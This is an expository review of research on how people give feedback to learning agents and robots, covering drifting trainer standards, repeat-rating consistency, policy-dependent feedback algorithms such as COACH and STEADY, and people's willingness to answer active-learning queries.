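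More feedback did not reliably produce a better agent. The group that gave the most feedback had the worst agents on average, and the group with the best agents gave feedback only about 40% as often per step as people who saw just the game. However, the differences in lines cleared are not statistically significant (p = 0.27 for past scores and 0.24 for uncertainty, each compared with the game alone). Li and colleagues found that people who saw the uncertainty chart spread their feedback over a wider range of boards, including badly shaped stacks that a good player would seldom meet. These trainers seem to have been trying to lower the uncertainty bars instead of improving the agent's play.

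In their second experiment, Knox and colleagues tried to get the trainer's attention by having the agent make worse moves when the trainer stopped giving feedback. The agent tracked the frequency of feedback as a weighted average between 0 and 1, in which each step counted a fifth as much as the step after it. After a long run of feedback, one step without any cut the frequency from 1 to 0.2. The agent then chose at random among five placements, ranging from the one it rated best to the one it rated worst, and a lower frequency made the bad ones more likely.

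This group had 30 students. Another 30 trained agents that misbehaved according to the silences of a matched student in the first group, so the bad moves were unrelated to what the students training them did. Another 19 trained ordinary agents, which always chose the placement they rated best. The three groups gave feedback about equally often, and the ordinary agents learned to play significantly better than both kinds of misbehaving agent.

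The researchers then looked only at trainers whose agents consistently cleared more than ten lines a game, because deliberate bad moves hardly stand out when an agent always plays badly. Among these, the ten students whose agents reacted to silence gave more feedback than the 16 with ordinary agents, but the difference was only marginally significant (p < 0.1). Choosing trainers by their results also makes the comparison less reliable. If the effect is real, some trainers who had gone quiet could still respond but saw no need to.

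Perhaps the extra feedback didn't help because much of it was about bad placements. An agent needs to distinguish the best move from the second best, and learning exactly how bad the worst move is can even make a simple reward model less accurate on good moves. Knox and colleagues also consider whether the agents' misbehaviour frustrated trainers and made their judgements worse. They suggest checking this by replacing the trainers' judgements with those of a fixed formula and retraining the agents on the same moves.

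Knox and colleagues first tested whether people give less feedback because they think the pupil has learned enough. They told 27 students that the agent was learning from them, and 30 others that they were critiquing a recording of a learning agent. The two groups gave feedback about equally often throughout, and the resulting agents played about equally well. The Bayes factors were 4.7 for the amount of feedback and 4.3 for performance, so the results were more than four times as probable if the students' role made no difference as under the range of differences the researchers considered. Some of the researchers had expected the first group, but not the second, to give much less feedback once the agent played reasonably well.

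This is moderate evidence that believing one is a teacher matters little. It does not rule out that people's standards changed, because both groups watched an agent learn and could have judged each move against the agent's recent play.

### One step, three histories

In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested whether trainers' standards change by having people judge the same behaviour after different histories. Crowdworkers trained a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square as quickly as possible without crossing any green ones. A "bad" dog walked straight through the green, an "alright" dog took a detour around it, and a "good" dog took the shortest permitted route. The researchers showed each worker examples of all three and told them which kind their own dog had become through earlier training.

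After every step, the worker rated the dog with a slider that ran from −50 to 50. Its labels included praise, treats, scolding and a mild electric shock, and zero meant doing nothing. Each dog made three walks, which the researchers had programmed in advance, so the feedback didn't change them. On the first two walks, the dog's behavior was bad, alright or good, depending on the worker's group. On the third, every dog took the alright route. The researchers compared the ratings of the first step of that walk.

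| Dog's first two walks | Mean rating | Median rating |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

Workers whose dog had been bad tended to praise the step, while workers in the other two groups tended to punish it. The first group differed significantly from each of the other two (p < 0.01), which did not differ significantly from each other. Fatigue cannot explain this, because every group was equally far into a very short session.

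The evidence has some weaknesses. MacGlashan and colleagues describe the experiment without giving the number of participants. The claim that workers praised the improved dog, rather than just punishing it less, depends on a one-sided test with p just under 0.05. A two-sided test would give about 0.09. The dogs also ignored all feedback, so workers who had already punished the alright dog twice for the same detour may have been losing patience with it. No one appears to have published a replication, successful or failed, although the result is easy to check and later algorithms rely on it.

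### The advantage function and COACH

MacGlashan and colleagues propose that feedback resembles a quantity called the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the return the agent can expect from taking action a in state s and then following its current policy. V(s) is the average of Q over the actions available in s, weighted by how likely the current policy is to choose each one. The advantage is therefore how much better or worse an action is than what the agent usually does in that state.

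Suppose a dog at the start of its walk can go through the green (Q = 0), take the detour (Q = 6) or take the shortest permitted route (Q = 10). For simplicity, these values stay fixed while the dog's habits change.

| Stage of training | Probability of green, detour, shortest | V | Advantage of detour | Advantage of shortest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 90%, 5%, 5% | 0.8 | +5.2 | +9.2 |
| Middle | 20%, 60%, 20% | 5.6 | +0.4 | +4.4 |
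| Late | 5%, 5%, 90% | 9.3 | −3.3 | +0.7 |

The dog gets praise for the detour early in training and blame for it later, although the detour is worth 6 throughout. Praise for the shortest route shrinks as the dog takes it more often, and would reach zero if the dog always took it. Professional animal trainers learn to do both on purpose, rewarding a poor attempt that improves on the last one and rewarding a good habit less as it becomes established.

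TAMER can go wrong with such feedback because it treats every rating as a sample of one fixed function. In the example, it would learn early in training that the detour is worth about 5.2 and the shortest route about 9.2. As the dog masters the shortest route, the trainer praises it less and its learned value falls. The detour's value stays at 5.2 because nobody has rated it for a while. When the value of the shortest route drops below that, the dog goes back to the detour. A trainer who stopped giving feedback would not cause this problem under TAMER's original rule, which ignores silence.

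MacGlashan and colleagues produced this kind of unlearning on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot. They used many rapid rewards to train a TAMER agent to stay still when it saw a ball, and then to move forward when it saw a cylinder. When the robot was shown both objects, it correctly stayed still. The trainer rewarded it once for this, and it then moved forward. A single reward was much less than the robot had learned to predict for staying still, so the robot lowered that prediction below its prediction for moving.

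Their alternative is COACH, short for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans. It has no reward model, and uses feedback f to change the policy directly. If θ stands for the numbers that determine the policy π, the update is

Δθ = α × f × ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

where α is a step size and ∇π(s, a) is the direction in which to change θ to make action a more likely. Dividing by π(s, a) makes up for the fact that the trainer seldom sees rare actions. Praise makes an action more likely, blame makes it less likely, and silence changes nothing. In the early stage of the example, with a common form of policy that has one adjustable number per action and a step size of 0.1, a rating of +5.2 for the detour raises its probability from 5% to about 12%. Late in training, a rating of +0.7 for the shortest route still makes that route slightly more likely.

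If average feedback equals the advantage, COACH converges to a policy that no small change can improve. The same result holds if feedback equals Q(s, a) minus any amount that is the same for every action in the state, so the trainer does not have to get V exactly right. The probabilities of all the actions must add up to 1, so adding a constant to every rating pushes those probabilities up and down by amounts that cancel out on average. In theory, COACH can therefore cope with a trainer who becomes stricter or more generous for any reason, as long as the change applies equally to all the actions in a state. In a short session, however, the cancellation may be far from complete.

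That tolerance is useful because the crowdworkers' ratings don't match the advantage function very well. A detour has an advantage of zero for a dog that always takes it, but workers rated it −18.3 on average. If the ratings had followed the advantage function, workers whose dog had been good would have rated the detour most harshly, but they didn't. Workers may have been comparing the dog's behavior both with its past behavior and with a fixed idea of the right route, which the instructions had given them.

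The robot trials of COACH provide little evidence about non-expert trainers, because the trainer was one of the paper's authors, who deliberately reduced praise as the robot improved. The TurtleBot chose an action every 33 milliseconds, and COACH credited each button press to the action six steps (about 0.2 seconds) earlier. COACH learned five behaviours in under two minutes each, while TAMER learned only the three simpler ones.

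Policy-dependent feedback also requires the trainer to know how the agent usually behaves. Trainers can learn this only by watching, which is difficult when the agent chooses at random among several likely actions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), which extends COACH to neural networks, therefore has the agent always take its most probable action. The update mathematically requires random choices, but the paper prioritizes helping trainers understand what they are judging. It also argues that people become frustrated when they cannot see their feedback having an effect.

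### Higher standards for better robots

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, studied a related question with a real robot arm. Sixty people each supervised the arm through 64 attempts to put a coloured shape into the matching hole. They could take hold of the arm and guide it if it seemed to be heading for the wrong place. Without help, the arm would have succeeded on 75% of attempts for half the participants and 25% for the other half. The researchers told everyone that the robot was learning from them, but it was following a fixed plan.

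People failed to correct 2.8% of the competent robot's errors and 11.3% of the incompetent robot's. The researchers had expected people to trust the competent robot and therefore miss more of its errors. People also made unnecessary corrections to 9.8% of the competent robot's successful attempts, compared with 2.0% for the incompetent one. When the arm moved in a direct or easily readable way, people stepped in about a second earlier with the competent robot. Wang and colleagues suggest that people expect more of a robot that usually succeeds and give a clumsy one the benefit of the doubt.

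As in the dog experiment, people were stricter with the better performer. But here the robot's ability never changed, and people were deciding whether to intervene, not how to rate an action. Effort may also have affected the result. The incompetent robot made 48 errors that needed a physical correction, compared with 16 for the competent one, and some people may have left a few uncorrected.

The results also affect how a learning algorithm should interpret silence from the trainer. The rates above imply that about 26% of uncorrected attempts were failures with the incompetent robot, and 1% with the competent one. Wang and colleagues instead report 4.1% and 7.1%, and recommend trusting silence less when the robot is competent. Those reported percentages are hard to reconcile with their other results, so designers should be wary of the recommendation.

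### Learning how to teach

Wang and colleagues also found that people missed more errors in the first half of the session than in the second (p = 0.0095). Growing fatigue would have had the opposite effect, so practice seems to have outweighed any tiredness over the 64 attempts. People may have been learning how the arm moved, what counted as an error, or how to correct one in time.

Dallas, Dallas and Louie (2026), in *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics*, reviewed 20 papers on teaching robots, selected from the references of an earlier article, and found that people judge whether a robot is learning mainly from its visible behaviour. In several studies the robot learned nothing, but scripted movements or glances made it look responsive, and people exaggerated their demonstrations or changed their timing to suit it. In others, where the robot learned only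 after the teaching ended, people tended to repeat similar demonstrations because they could not tell what the robot still needed.

Trainers can therefore change their feedback in response to progress they only imagine. If an algorithm uses the agent's actual policy to correct for policy-dependent feedback, its correction will be wrong when the trainer thinks the agent is better than it is.

Most of these experiments lasted less than an hour, which gave trainers little time to become better teachers. *Longitudinal Robot Learning from Demonstration with Care Providers in a Home Environment* (2026) describes a longer design. Professional and family carers of older adults teach tasks to a pair of robot arms in a home-like laboratory. One group makes three visits, the first to practise teaching, and another group skips that first visit. Comparing the groups on the later visits can separate the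 effect of teaching experience from that of time spent in a single session. The researchers also measure workload and how accurately people predict the robot's performance.

### Showing old behaviour again

None of these experiments compared fatigue and a raised standard as explanations for changing feedback in the same session. A researcher could do so by recording an agent's early behaviour and showing it to the trainer again near the end. For example, after 20 minutes with an agent that has become good at Tetris, a trainer would see recordings of three placements they had already judged: a mediocre one from the third minute, an obviously excellent one and an obviously terrible one.

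A tired trainer should respond less often or more slowly to all three placements, and make more mistakes on the obvious ones. A trainer whose standard has risen should still judge the obvious placements correctly and promptly, but mark down the mediocre one. To help distinguish the two, half the trainers could take a break before the recordings, which should reduce the effects of fatigue but not lower a raised standard. Some could also spend the same 20 minutes with an agent that never improves. If they also mark down the mediocre placement, the agent's progress is not the cause.

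The researcher would also have to decide what to tell trainers about the recordings. A trainer who thinks the mediocre placement is the agent's latest move may punish the agent for getting worse. If the researcher says instead that the placement comes from a beginner, a trainer who judges each agent against its own skill should be lenient again, while a trainer whose standard for Tetris has permanently risen should still rate it low.

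## Repeat-rating experiments: agreement with oneself and with others

During live training, feedback may change because the agent has changed. Yu and colleagues ruled this out in a 2023 experiment by showing crowdworkers the same recordings of a robot twice, without telling them about the repetition, so any difference between the two sets of ratings came from the crowdworkers.

### The same hundred clips, twice

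The robot had to press a green button. Each three-second clip showed one action, in which the arm moved four or five centimetres in a single direction. The clips came from six attempts, three successful and three failed, and workers watched them in order. After clip 100, the sequence began again. Three robotics experts who tried the study beforehand did not notice the repeat.

Forty-five workers labelled each clip good or bad, and another 45 scored it from 0 to 10. Workers in both groups took about half an hour on average. The table compares their average self-agreement with what random answers would produce.

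| Type of label | Counts as the same if | Workers | Random choice over the whole scale | Random choice among four adjacent scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good or bad | identical | 76.3% | 50% | – |
| 0 to 10 | identical | 25.2% | 9% | 25% |
| 0 to 10 | at most 1 apart | 58.2% | 26% | 63% |
| 0 to 10 | at most 2 apart | 77.7% | 40% | 88% |

With a tolerance of two points, scores were about as consistent as good/bad labels (p = 0.775). But a wider tolerance also raises agreement by chance, especially if people use only part of the scale. Someone who ignored the robot and picked 5, 6, 7 or 8 at random would repeat a score exactly as often as the real workers did, and would be more consistent than them at both wider tolerances. The workers probably weren't scoring at random, because robots later learned the task from their scores, but these percentages alone can't rule that out. The correlation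 between a person's first and second scores would be a better measure, since it is high only if the same clips get the higher scores both times.

### From self-agreement to a flip rate

Suppose a worker has a fixed standard and presses the wrong key with probability e, independently each time and equally often for good and bad clips. The two labels for a clip agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

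self-agreement = (1 − e)² + e²

If a is the self-agreement and e is the flip rate, the solution below one half is e = (1 − √(2a − 1))/2. For a = 0.763, e is about 14%, or one label in seven. Christiano and colleagues assumed 5% wrong answers for obvious pairs, which would correspond to self-agreement of 90.5%. Workers may have made more errors here because it is hard to tell whether a four-centimetre move helps.

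The formula misses constant bias because such bias does not lower self-agreement. For example, a worker who misjudges depth in the video makes the same mistake both times. If some errors repeat in this way, the true error rate is above 14%.

The average may also hide large differences between workers. For example, if a quarter of them pressed keys at random and the rest had self-agreement of 85%, the average would still be 76%. The flip rates would be 50% for the random workers and 8% for the rest, so removing the random workers would lower the average flip rate from 19% to 8%.

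Finally, the formula assumes that a worker's standard is the same in both sessions. Birnbaum and Bahra (2012), in *Separating response variability from structural inconsistency*, use a theory of repeated choices that makes this assumption only within a block of questions. In this theory, different answers to the same question within a block are due to error, but different answers across blocks may also reflect a change in preference. In the robot experiment, every repeat fell in a different block. Showing some clips twice in the first session and once more in the second would help separate error from drift in the worker's standard.

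### Shifts between the sessions

There is good evidence that workers' standards changed. Yu and colleagues counted a worker as biased in the second session if their share of "good" labels had changed by more than five percentage points, or their average score by more than half a point. Of the 90 workers, only 12 who gave good/bad labels and four who gave scores stayed within those limits. Of the other 74 workers, 48 had become more generous and 26 stricter.

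With a flip rate of 14% and no drift, about a quarter of workers would change their share of "good" labels by more than five points by chance, but 33 of 45 did. After correcting for the number of tests, Yu and colleagues found a significant change in 15 of the 45 workers who gave labels and 27 of the 45 who gave scores. Their test treated the two sessions as if they contained different clips, so it probably missed some smaller shifts.

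The flip rate of 14% therefore includes some drift. A typical worker changed about 24 labels in 100, and random errors alone would produce about 12 changes in each direction. If instead 17 clips went from bad to good and seven from good to bad, random errors could explain only about 14 of the changes, seven in each direction, and the flip rate would be nearer 8%.

The cause of the drift is unclear. Yu and colleagues suggest that ratings rose because the task was simple and people expected the robot to do well. Tired workers might also have defaulted to a favourite answer. A rising standard would have made people stricter, so it can't explain why most became more generous.

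### The influence of what came before

Ratings also depend on what a person has just watched. *Yesterday's Reward is Today's Punishment* (Ramesh, Liu and colleagues, 2020) reports six experiments with 900 crowdworkers in all. Each worker watched two videos of programs playing an Atari game and rated each performance from 1 (terrible) to 5 (excellent). The second video showed a moderately good player, and the first showed a beginner, an expert or another moderately good player. The researchers used the control group's rating of its first video as the baseline.

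In all three games, workers rated the moderate player higher after seeing a beginner and lower after seeing an expert. The test statistics imply a moderate effect. If workers who had just seen an expert were randomly paired with workers from the control group, those who had seen the expert would give the lower rating in 63% to 66% of pairs, counting ties as half. With no effect, this would be 50%. A general tendency to rate second videos higher or lower cannot explain shifts in opposite directions.

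The effect of seeing a beginner remained when the game score was displayed, but the effect of seeing an expert was no longer clearly significant (p = 0.07). The first video made no significant difference for a player at 80% of its training. Ramesh and colleagues suspect that workers could hardly tell this player from the expert.

*Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (2025) reports a similar pattern for looks. People rated a cute robot cuter when they saw it after a plain one (4.29 against 3.71), and the plain robot less cute when they saw it after the cute one (2.43 against 3.14). These differences are smaller than the spread between raters, so they are only suggestive.

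This kind of contrast could partly explain the policy-dependent feedback that MacGlashan and colleagues found, since a person who has just watched good behaviour becomes stricter whether or not the agent is learning. The contrast would not lower self-agreement in the button-pressing experiment, because nearly every clip followed the same clip in both sessions. Shuffling the clips in the second session would have revealed the effect.

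### Agreement between trainers

Yu and colleagues also compared each worker's ratings with those of the 44 others in the same group. On average, a worker who gave good/bad labels differed significantly from 58.1% of them, and a worker who gave scores differed from 84.4%.

These percentages are weak evidence of whether people agreed on which moves were good. The test compares how often two people used each rating, without matching the clips. If one worker always scored two points higher than another, the test would count them as different even though they ranked every clip identically. It would also count two workers as alike if each called 60 clips good, even if they chose mostly different clips. The results mainly show that people use a scale differently, which matters when a designer pools feedback from several trainers.

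Experts can agree much more closely. In *Eval-Actions* (2026), ten experts scored robot performances from 1 to 10, with an intraclass correlation of 0.88. About 88% of the variation in individual scores therefore came from differences between performances, and the rest from differences between experts or random error. The experts' agreement may reflect their expertise, but it may also reflect that they watched whole attempts and knew whether each had succeeded.

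People agree less when their judgements depend on values. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), nine people judged 50 scenarios based on the Moral Machine, a set of dilemmas for self-driving cars. Their agreement was 0.46 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Repeat ratings can help show how much of the disagreement is real. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026) uses repeated answers from the same person to estimate noise in judgements about which actions a household or social robot should take, and treats differences between people as preferences to keep.

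### STEADY: learning each trainer's scale

A 6 may be praise from one trainer and criticism from another, so Yu and colleagues designed a filter called STEADY (Stabilizing TEacher Assessment DYnamics). It sorts a trainer's first 20 scores into a high group, above their average, and a low group. It then adds each new score to whichever group leaves the two further apart. It measures how far apart they are with the Wasserstein distance, the average number of points scores would have to move to turn one group into the other.

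Suppose a strict trainer's low scores are 2, 3 and 4 and their high scores are 6, 7 and 8. The distance between the two averages is 4. Adding a new 6 to the high group reduces this distance to 3.75, while adding it to the low group reduces it to 3.25, so STEADY treats the 6 as praise. For a generous trainer with low scores of 5, 6 and 7 and high scores of 8, 9 and 10, the distance is 3. It stays at 3 if the 6 joins the low group but falls to 2.25 if it joins the high group, so STEADY treats the 6 as criticism.

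STEADY also gives more weight to labels whose scores are at the outer edge of a group than to those near the other group. If a new score could plausibly belong to either group, the program swaps the lowest score of the high group with the highest score of the low group to reduce the overlap.

Yu and colleagues trained a separate TAMER agent on each worker's feedback and ran each agent ten times on the real robot. Returns could range from −50 to 14. The next table shows how far below STEADY the alternatives scored on average. All the differences were significant.

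| Feedback used for training | Return compared with STEADY |
|---|---|
| Good/bad labels | −4.2 |
| Scores minus 5 | −5.1 |
| Scores above 5 count as good, the rest as bad | −5.0 |
| Scores above the average of a 20-score window count as good, the rest as bad | −6.1 |

The last method performed worst, although it adapts fastest to a trainer's changing standard. This may be because the clips followed the robot through whole attempts. During a run of good moves the recent average is high, so the method turns some praise into criticism. An algorithm that corrects for drift has to distinguish better behaviour from more generous rating.

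STEADY keeps old scores in its groups, so it should handle a trainer's personal scale better than a late change in the trainer's standard. The trial also covered only one simple task, and the good/bad labels came from different people.

### Asking about progress

Another approach is to ask a question that people understand in the same way. Yu, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Progress Did I Make?*, showed crowdworkers five versions of a robot making tea. One group of 18 rated how much of the task the robot had completed, from 0 to 100, and another group of 18 scored its performance on the same scale.

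In one version, the robot dropped the cup at the start and then carried out the remaining steps. At the last step, the average progress rating was 23, but the average score was 91, about the same as for a perfect performance. Apparently, people giving scores judged the latest movement, while people rating progress judged the state of the task. In all four imperfect versions, progress ratings varied less between people than scores did, although the difference was clearly significant in only two.

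The researchers then recruited 40 passers-by with no experience of robots to add a topping to ice cream using a remote-controlled arm. Each watched a replay of their own attempt, which paused ten times so they could rate progress and give a score. The average standard deviation between people was 11.6 for progress and 25.5 for scores. Part of this gap comes from the measures themselves, because progress in a successful attempt must start near 0 and end near 100, whereas people's opinions of how well they controlled the arm could differ for good reasons. Progress ratings also don't measure quality. When the tea robot dropped the cup onto the table without spoiling the task, final progress was almost the same as for the perfect version.

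### When labels contradict the coded reward

When a programmer has written a reward for a task, researchers can check people's preference labels against it. In *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) compared two sets of preference labels with the coded reward for a simulated robot hand holding a pen. The labels contradicted the reward in 60% of cases in one set and 55% in the other. Yang and colleagues call this disagreement noise and conclude that poor labels limit what their agents can learn.

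Random error is not enough to produce such figures. Let d be the share of pairs on which the labeller's own standard disagrees with the coded reward. A label contradicts the reward if the two standards differ and the labeller makes no slip, or if they agree and the labeller does slip:

contradiction rate = d(1 − e) + (1 − d)e

If the standards always agree, d is zero and the contradiction rate equals the flip rate, which would be only 50% even for someone who answered at random. A contradiction rate of 60% requires the standards to differ on about 64% of pairs if the flip rate is 14%, and on 60% if there are no slips. Asking the labellers to judge the same pairs again would give an estimate of e.

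However, the samples are small. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) reports 100 pairs per pen set, which gives a margin of error of about ten percentage points. Both results are therefore compatible with 50%, which would mean the labels are unrelated to reward. The labellers were domain experts with written criteria, so carelessness is a less likely explanation, and these figures are not evidence about non-expert trainers.

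The labels come from *Preference Transformer* (2023), which reported frequent disagreement between people and coded rewards in other tasks too. In one example, a labeller compared a clip of a simulated four-legged robot that had flipped onto its back close to its goal with a clip in which the robot was still upright. The labeller chose the upright robot, while a program that followed the coded reward picked the flipped one because it was close to the goal. Labellers had instructions to mark down falls, which the coded reward did not account for.

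People may prefer a clip with a lower total reward even when they can see the totals. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) showed five volunteers each clip's total reward as a tiebreaker. In some comparisons, most of them chose the clip with the lower total because the robot in the other clip looked clumsy or moved in a way that looked indirect.

People may also be judging decisions instead of results. Suppose two delivery vehicles each use two units of fuel in a clip, but only one drives towards its destination. Their summed rewards are equal, yet most people would prefer the one going the right way. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) describes a model of preference based on regret, which measures how far each action falls short of the best one available. In a delivery task, *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) found that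 a regret model learned near-optimal behaviour from small sets of human labels more often than a model based on summed reward. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) also shows that training people, or giving them extra information, can move their choices towards either model.

Crowdworkers without experience in machine learning have labelled the same two pen tasks. In *Uni-RLHF*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) gave about 100 workers instructions and five worked examples, and discarded labels from anyone who did badly on expert-labelled pairs. In a separate driving task, this procedure raised agreement with experts to 98%, partly because it removed workers who disagreed with them. Yuan and colleagues then trained agents on the pen tasks, using the crowd's labels and labels that a program derived from the coded reward. The table gives the results for one learning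 algorithm with two kinds of reward model.

| Pen data set | Simple network, crowd labels | Simple network, program's labels | Transformer, crowd labels | Transformer, program's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 57.3 | 50.2 | 66.1 | 63.7 |
| Cloned | 62.9 | 59.9 | 62.3 | 64.7 |

These scores measure the coded reward, so the program's labels should have had an advantage, but the crowd's labels did about as well. Either the crowd's labels were informative, or the labels hardly mattered because the agents could learn mainly from the recorded behaviour. The second possibility would also explain how Yang and colleagues' agents beat both rival methods on one pen task after learning from labels that were supposedly more than half wrong. The contradiction rates of 60% and 55% are therefore more likely to reflect a different view of the task than human error, so it would be a mistake to use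 them as flip rates.

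## Studies of workload and of people's reluctance to answer label queries

Yu and colleagues' crowdworkers rated clips because that was their job, but someone teaching a robot at home can ignore a question, answer it without thinking, or give up. This matters most for active learning, in which the program picks the item whose label would be most informative and requests that label from a person. Active learning can greatly reduce the number of labels a program needs, but it assumes an oracle who will answer every query.

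### Why well-chosen questions save labels

In *Transparent Active Learning for Robots*, Chao, Cakmak and Thomaz (2010) give the example of a robot that has to learn which paper shapes belong to a category. The right rule is "red", but the robot's program also has to allow for rules based on size and shape. The teacher first shows the robot a small red circle and says that it belongs. Seven rules fit this label: red, small, circle, red and small, red and circle, small and circle, and all three together. Three more labels are enough to find the right one.

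| Next item | Rules that predict yes | Rules that predict no | Teacher's answer | Rules left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small green circle | 3 | 4 | no | 4 |
| Large red circle | 2 | 2 | yes | 2 |
| Small red square | 1 | 1 | yes | 1 |

Each item divides the remaining rules about evenly, so either answer removes about half of them. If the second item had been a large green square, all seven rules would have predicted no, and the answer would not have removed any of them. The method, known as query by committee, counts each remaining rule's prediction as a vote and asks about the item with the closest vote.

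Well-chosen questions save more labeling in bigger problems. In a later experiment with the same robot, each item was one of 552 possible pairs of shapes, and each pair had six attributes. One positive example leaves 63 possible rules, and six well-chosen questions can be enough to find the right one. A randomly chosen pair shares only about two attributes with the first example, so if the teacher says it doesn't belong, the program can rule out just three of the 63 rules.

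The same idea works for reward models. In simulations for *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, White, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained several reward models on the same labels and asked for a rating of the clip on which the models' predictions differed most.

With fewer labels, each mistake does more damage. At the 14% flip rate implied by Yu and colleagues' good/bad labels, a person gets six answers in a row right only about 40% of the time. The robot's program kept whichever rules agreed with the most answers, so it could recover from a mistake, but only if the teacher gave more than the minimum number of labels. The teacher also has to answer questions in an order that suits the program but may make little sense to a person.

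### Teaching a robot that asks questions

In *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners*, Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz (2010) tested active learning with 24 people and a humanoid robot called Simon. Each person taught Simon four concepts, such as "house", which meant a pink triangle above a square of any colour. To teach "house", they put two paper shapes on a table and told Simon whether the pair was a house. They could also test Simon by asking it to guess.

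Simon's questions were requests for a particular example, such as replacing the bottom shape with a large pink circle. Each concept went with a different rule for when Simon asked:

- never
- after every label
- only after a label that had taught it nothing, or when more than 80% of possible pairs would teach it nothing
- only when the teacher invited questions

The researchers stressed that people did not have to do what Simon asked.

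When Simon asked no questions, only six of the 24 people taught it exactly the right rule. All three kinds of questioning led to significantly more accurate learning from fewer examples, with no significant difference between them. But questions didn't save people time, because they often carried on teaching after Simon had already found the right rule. Without questions, people tended to overestimate what Simon had learned.

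On average, people preferred a robot that asked questions. They found it more intelligent and more enjoyable to teach, and one described teaching the silent version as "very dull". They rated the robot that asked constantly the easiest of the four versions to teach, although one person said this was because it required no thinking. Others felt bombarded with questions or felt that they had only a minor role. Asked to choose between the two versions that asked less often, two thirds preferred the one that asked only when invited.

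The design makes these preferences hard to interpret. Everyone taught the silent version first, so they had more practice by the time they heard any questions. People also taught each version a different concept, and many judged how easy a version was by how natural its concept seemed.

Cakmak and colleagues expected constant questions to discourage people from answering, but people answered a larger share of them than of the occasional ones. One likely reason is that Simon could ask to change only one shape at a time, so it sometimes had to request an intermediate step whose label it could already predict. These pointless questions were more common in the two versions that asked less often, and some people spotted them by testing Simon on the requested pair. Another possible reason is that teachers who had led from the start were unwilling to hand over control.

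Even among the questions that would have taught Simon something, people declined a larger share when it asked after every label. So both the number of questions and their apparent usefulness seem to affect whether people answer.

### How reluctant are people?

This experiment is the main source for the widely repeated claim that users are not necessarily willing to be simple oracles who keep telling a computer whether it is right or wrong. Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues (2014) draw this conclusion in *Power to the People*, a review of how people interact with learning systems. They report that Simon's constant questions annoyed people, some of whom said the questions made them "turn their brain off" or "lose track of what they were teaching".

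Despite these complaints, people generally preferred questions to silence, and Simon learned about as well by asking constantly as by asking occasionally. Even if some teachers stopped thinking, their answers were good enough for a task that needed few labels. The experiment does not show whether answers would get worse over hundreds of questions.

The review's other example is a website that recommended films. For *Simultaneous Learning and Covering with Adversarial Noise*, Guillory and Bilmes (2011) built three versions of the site and received 59 survey responses. The site asked questions such as whether users wanted a comedy or something from the 1990s. The first version dropped a film as soon as one answer ruled it out. The second dropped a film only after two such answers, so that a single mistake would not remove a suitable film, but it had to ask more questions as a result.

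Users agreed that the questions were easy to answer, with average scores of 4.14 and 4.00 out of 5 for the two versions. They were less happy with the number of questions, scoring the first version 3.44 and the second 2.83. Several said that the second version asked too many, and one found its questions too similar to earlier ones. Protecting the system from mistakes had made users less patient. This finding is milder than the review suggests, and the questions were about users' tastes rather than whether the system was right.

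The two studies together support the narrower claim that people dislike long runs of questions that seem repetitive or pointless. Both measured annoyance by asking participants about it, and neither followed them for the weeks it would take a talking robot to lose its novelty. Some newer work uses more natural settings. In a doctoral thesis, Tarakli (2025) had primary school pupils teach robots in their classrooms through evaluative feedback, with several one-to-one sessions running at once.

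A program can also show its uncertainty without asking questions. In Li and colleagues' Tetris experiment, this led trainers to give more feedback, but the resulting agents were no better.

### What people do when they have more options

When people can teach in several ways, they seldom rely on feedback alone. Amershi and colleagues describe a 2011 experiment by Kaochar and colleagues in which people taught a simulated drone to carry out missions by demonstrating a mission, giving feedback or providing an example of a concept. Nobody taught only by feedback, and most used it after they had taught in another way. A hidden person controlled the drone's responses, so the experiment did not measure how well a real program would have learned from this teaching.

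In a 2007 study by Stumpf and colleagues, which the same review describes, people saw paper mock-ups of a program that sorted email, with explanations of its decisions. The researchers invited them to correct its mistakes in any way they liked. The roughly 500 pieces of feedback included suggestions for new features the program should use and for giving some features more weight. The explanations probably encouraged people to give reasons, but a good/bad button would not have recorded any of these suggestions.

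People also ask about features when they are the learners. In *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions*, Cakmak and Thomaz (2012) showed 12 people videos of simple tasks and let them ask questions before trying the tasks themselves. On average they asked 41 questions, of which 82% were about features, such as whether it mattered which hand they used. Only 14% asked whether an action was correct. In a second experiment, people taught the robot Simon and answered its questions. They found questions about labels the easiest to answer but thought questions about features were the smartest.

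Difficulty therefore can't be the main objection to label questions, and the yes/no format can't be either, since 81% of the learners' own questions had it. People more likely object because they can't see the point of the questions. In the example with the red shapes, asking for the label of a large red circle right after the small red circle gives the program the same information as asking "Does size matter?", but the purpose of the second question is obvious.

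Another alternative is for trainers to tell the agent what to do next. Thomaz and Breazeal's participants tried to do this through the reward channel, and two later experiments directly compared such advice with evaluative feedback.

For *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2020) recruited 20 students with no experience of machine learning. Ten judged the Mountain Car agent's last action, and ten advised it whether to accelerate left or right. Each student had half a second per step to respond. The students who gave advice did so on more than twice as many steps as the others gave judgements (p = 0.04), and were nearly twice as accurate (p < 0.001). They also responded to a larger share of the available steps, but this difference could easily be chance (p = 0.11). Bignold and colleagues treat it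 as significant because they set an unusually lenient threshold of 0.1146, citing the small number of students.

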